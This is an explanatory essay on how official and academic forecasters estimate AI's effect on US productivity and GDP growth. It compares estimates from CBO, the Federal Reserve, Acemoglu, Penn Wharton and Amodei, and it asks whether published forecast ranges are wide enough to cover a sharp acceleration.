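Wages, which helped Kahn and Rich's model detect the acceleration of the 1990s, may be less useful now. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which by their reasoning is evidence against a higher productivity trend. But if AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, pay and productivity will no longer rise together, and the method could miss an acceleration.

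### What official forecasters expect

CBO has published the clearest official estimate of AI's effect on growth. In February 2026 it adjusted its growth forecast for AI for the first time, adding 0.1 percentage points a year, which would make output about 1% higher in 2036 than without the adjustment. CBO expects firms to use AI applications already in production to organise work better, so its estimate leaves out most of what future systems might do.

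The adjustment did not raise CBO's forecast of total growth. CBO (2026) says its projections for the years after 2026 are generally the same as those it made in January 2025, because faster productivity growth offsets other changes, including a smaller workforce. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it did a year earlier. CBO's own comparison is a better guide to how far its view has changed than the account from the think tank Third Way, which describes an increase from 1.6% to 1.8% a year.

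CBO has been cautious even compared with the simple updating rule that matched forecasters in the 1970s and 1990s. Under that rule, a forecaster who estimated trend growth at 1.4% at the end of 2022 and then saw four years of 2.4% growth would have raised the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, to 1.8%. That increase is four times CBO's adjustment for AI, although CBO also has other reasons for expecting productivity to grow faster than it did over the past decade.

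Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that if he were writing a forecast now he would include "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", but he doubted that anybody could know the right number. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses several scenarios instead of a single forecast, combining faster productivity growth with different amounts of inequality, job loss and income going to capital. Elmendorf cautioned that faster growth would not necessarily improve the budget, because the government would probably spend money helping people harmed by AI.

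CBO calculates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected, federal deficits will be about $300 billion larger over ten years. Luck estimates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned if all of the recent gain from slower growth in hours proves temporary.

Federal Reserve policymakers have been even slower to change their long-run forecast. Their median estimate of longer-run GDP growth was 1.8% in every set of projections from 2023 to 2025. Gulf Times reports that they expect AI to transform the economy but think it is too early to say how, and contrasts their caution with Greenspan's bet on computers. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), San Francisco Federal Reserve president Mary Daly called AI's effect on productivity uncertain and urged colleagues to look for early signs in data and businesses.

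White House officials have been much more optimistic. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, forecast growth of 5% in 2027. By August, Chinn found that GDP was following the average forecast in an April *Wall Street Journal* survey.

CBO's forecast of 2.2% growth in 2026 now looks too low. The think tank American Action Forum noted that it was below the forecasts of both the Federal Reserve and the Administration. If growth in the last quarter is 2.9%, as the Atlanta Federal Reserve estimated, growth for the year will also be about 2.9%. CBO saw a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.5% and 3.9%, and 2.9% is well inside that range, so it is weak evidence that CBO has missed a structural break.

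### How large could AI's effect be?

Economists' estimates depend mainly on how much work they expect AI to do. Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI, as Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he calculated the gain in total factor productivity as

gain in TFP = share of tasks that AI takes over or assists × average cost saving in those tasks

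He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and that using it would be profitable in about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. An average cost saving of about 14% on these tasks would raise TFP by roughly 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He considered even this too high, because early studies had measured AI's effect on tasks that were unusually easy to learn.

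The formula is reasonable for modest changes, but its result is only as reliable as its inputs, which Acemoglu took from studies of AI systems available in 2023 or earlier. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the formula would give a gain of 15% over ten years, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of scientific research.

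The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. At the other extreme, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI could raise GDP growth to between 5% and 10% a year. Ma reports both figures.

| Source | Estimate | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
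| Acemoglu | TFP at most 0.66% higher after ten years | less than 0.1 points |
| CBO | output 1% higher by 2036 | 0.1 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | output 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Moll and Imas | GDP growth of 4% to 5% | 2 to 3 points |
| Amodei | GDP growth of 5% to 10% | 3 to 8 points |

The last column compares the GDP forecasts with CBO's 1.8%. The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. More years of growth data would do little to narrow this gap, because the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use it. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to be optimistic, but he also sees new systems before economists do.

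### Are the forecast ranges wide enough?

CBO gives a two-thirds chance that GDP in current dollars will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 2.4 percentage points wide, 24 times the boost CBO expects from AI.

The range is almost wide enough to include a moderate acceleration. If real growth rose from 1.8% to 4% at the start of 2029 and inflation matched CBO's forecast, average growth over the twelve years would be just outside the range, about 1.5 points above its middle. If real growth rose to 10% instead, the average would be about 5.5 points above the middle.

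Research on longer periods supports wide forecast ranges. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of experts with a statistical method based on slow movements in past growth. Their main estimate was that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They considered growth much more uncertain than existing forecasts implied. Output per person in 2100 would be about 2.4 times its 2010 level if growth were one standard deviation below the estimate, and about 17 times if it were one standard deviation above.

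Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson (2022) tried to narrow such ranges in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. They used data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, so that each country's history could inform forecasts for the others. Their ranges were narrower than those based on one country at a time, but still very wide a century ahead.

A temporary explosion in growth is less extreme by these standards than it sounds. If world output per person grew by 20% a year for ten years and by 2.1% a year for the other eighty, growth would average about 3.9% a year over the ninety years. Christensen and colleagues' estimate implies about a 5% chance of an average at least that high, if its uncertainty follows a bell curve. Many steadier paths lead to the same average, so this does not mean they gave a decade of 20% growth a 5% chance.

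It is hard to tell from central forecasts whether forecasters take a new acceleration seriously. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 1.8% over the next few years, with a typical error of 1.2 points, but also sees a 10% chance that AI will raise growth to 10%. Including that chance moves the middle of the forecast range from 1.8% to about 2.0%, and the top of the two-thirds range from about 3.0% to 3.5%. CBO publishes the middle of its range and a two-thirds interval, so a small chance of explosive growth would barely change either. To show that chance, forecasters would have to publish the probability of growth above 5% or 10%.
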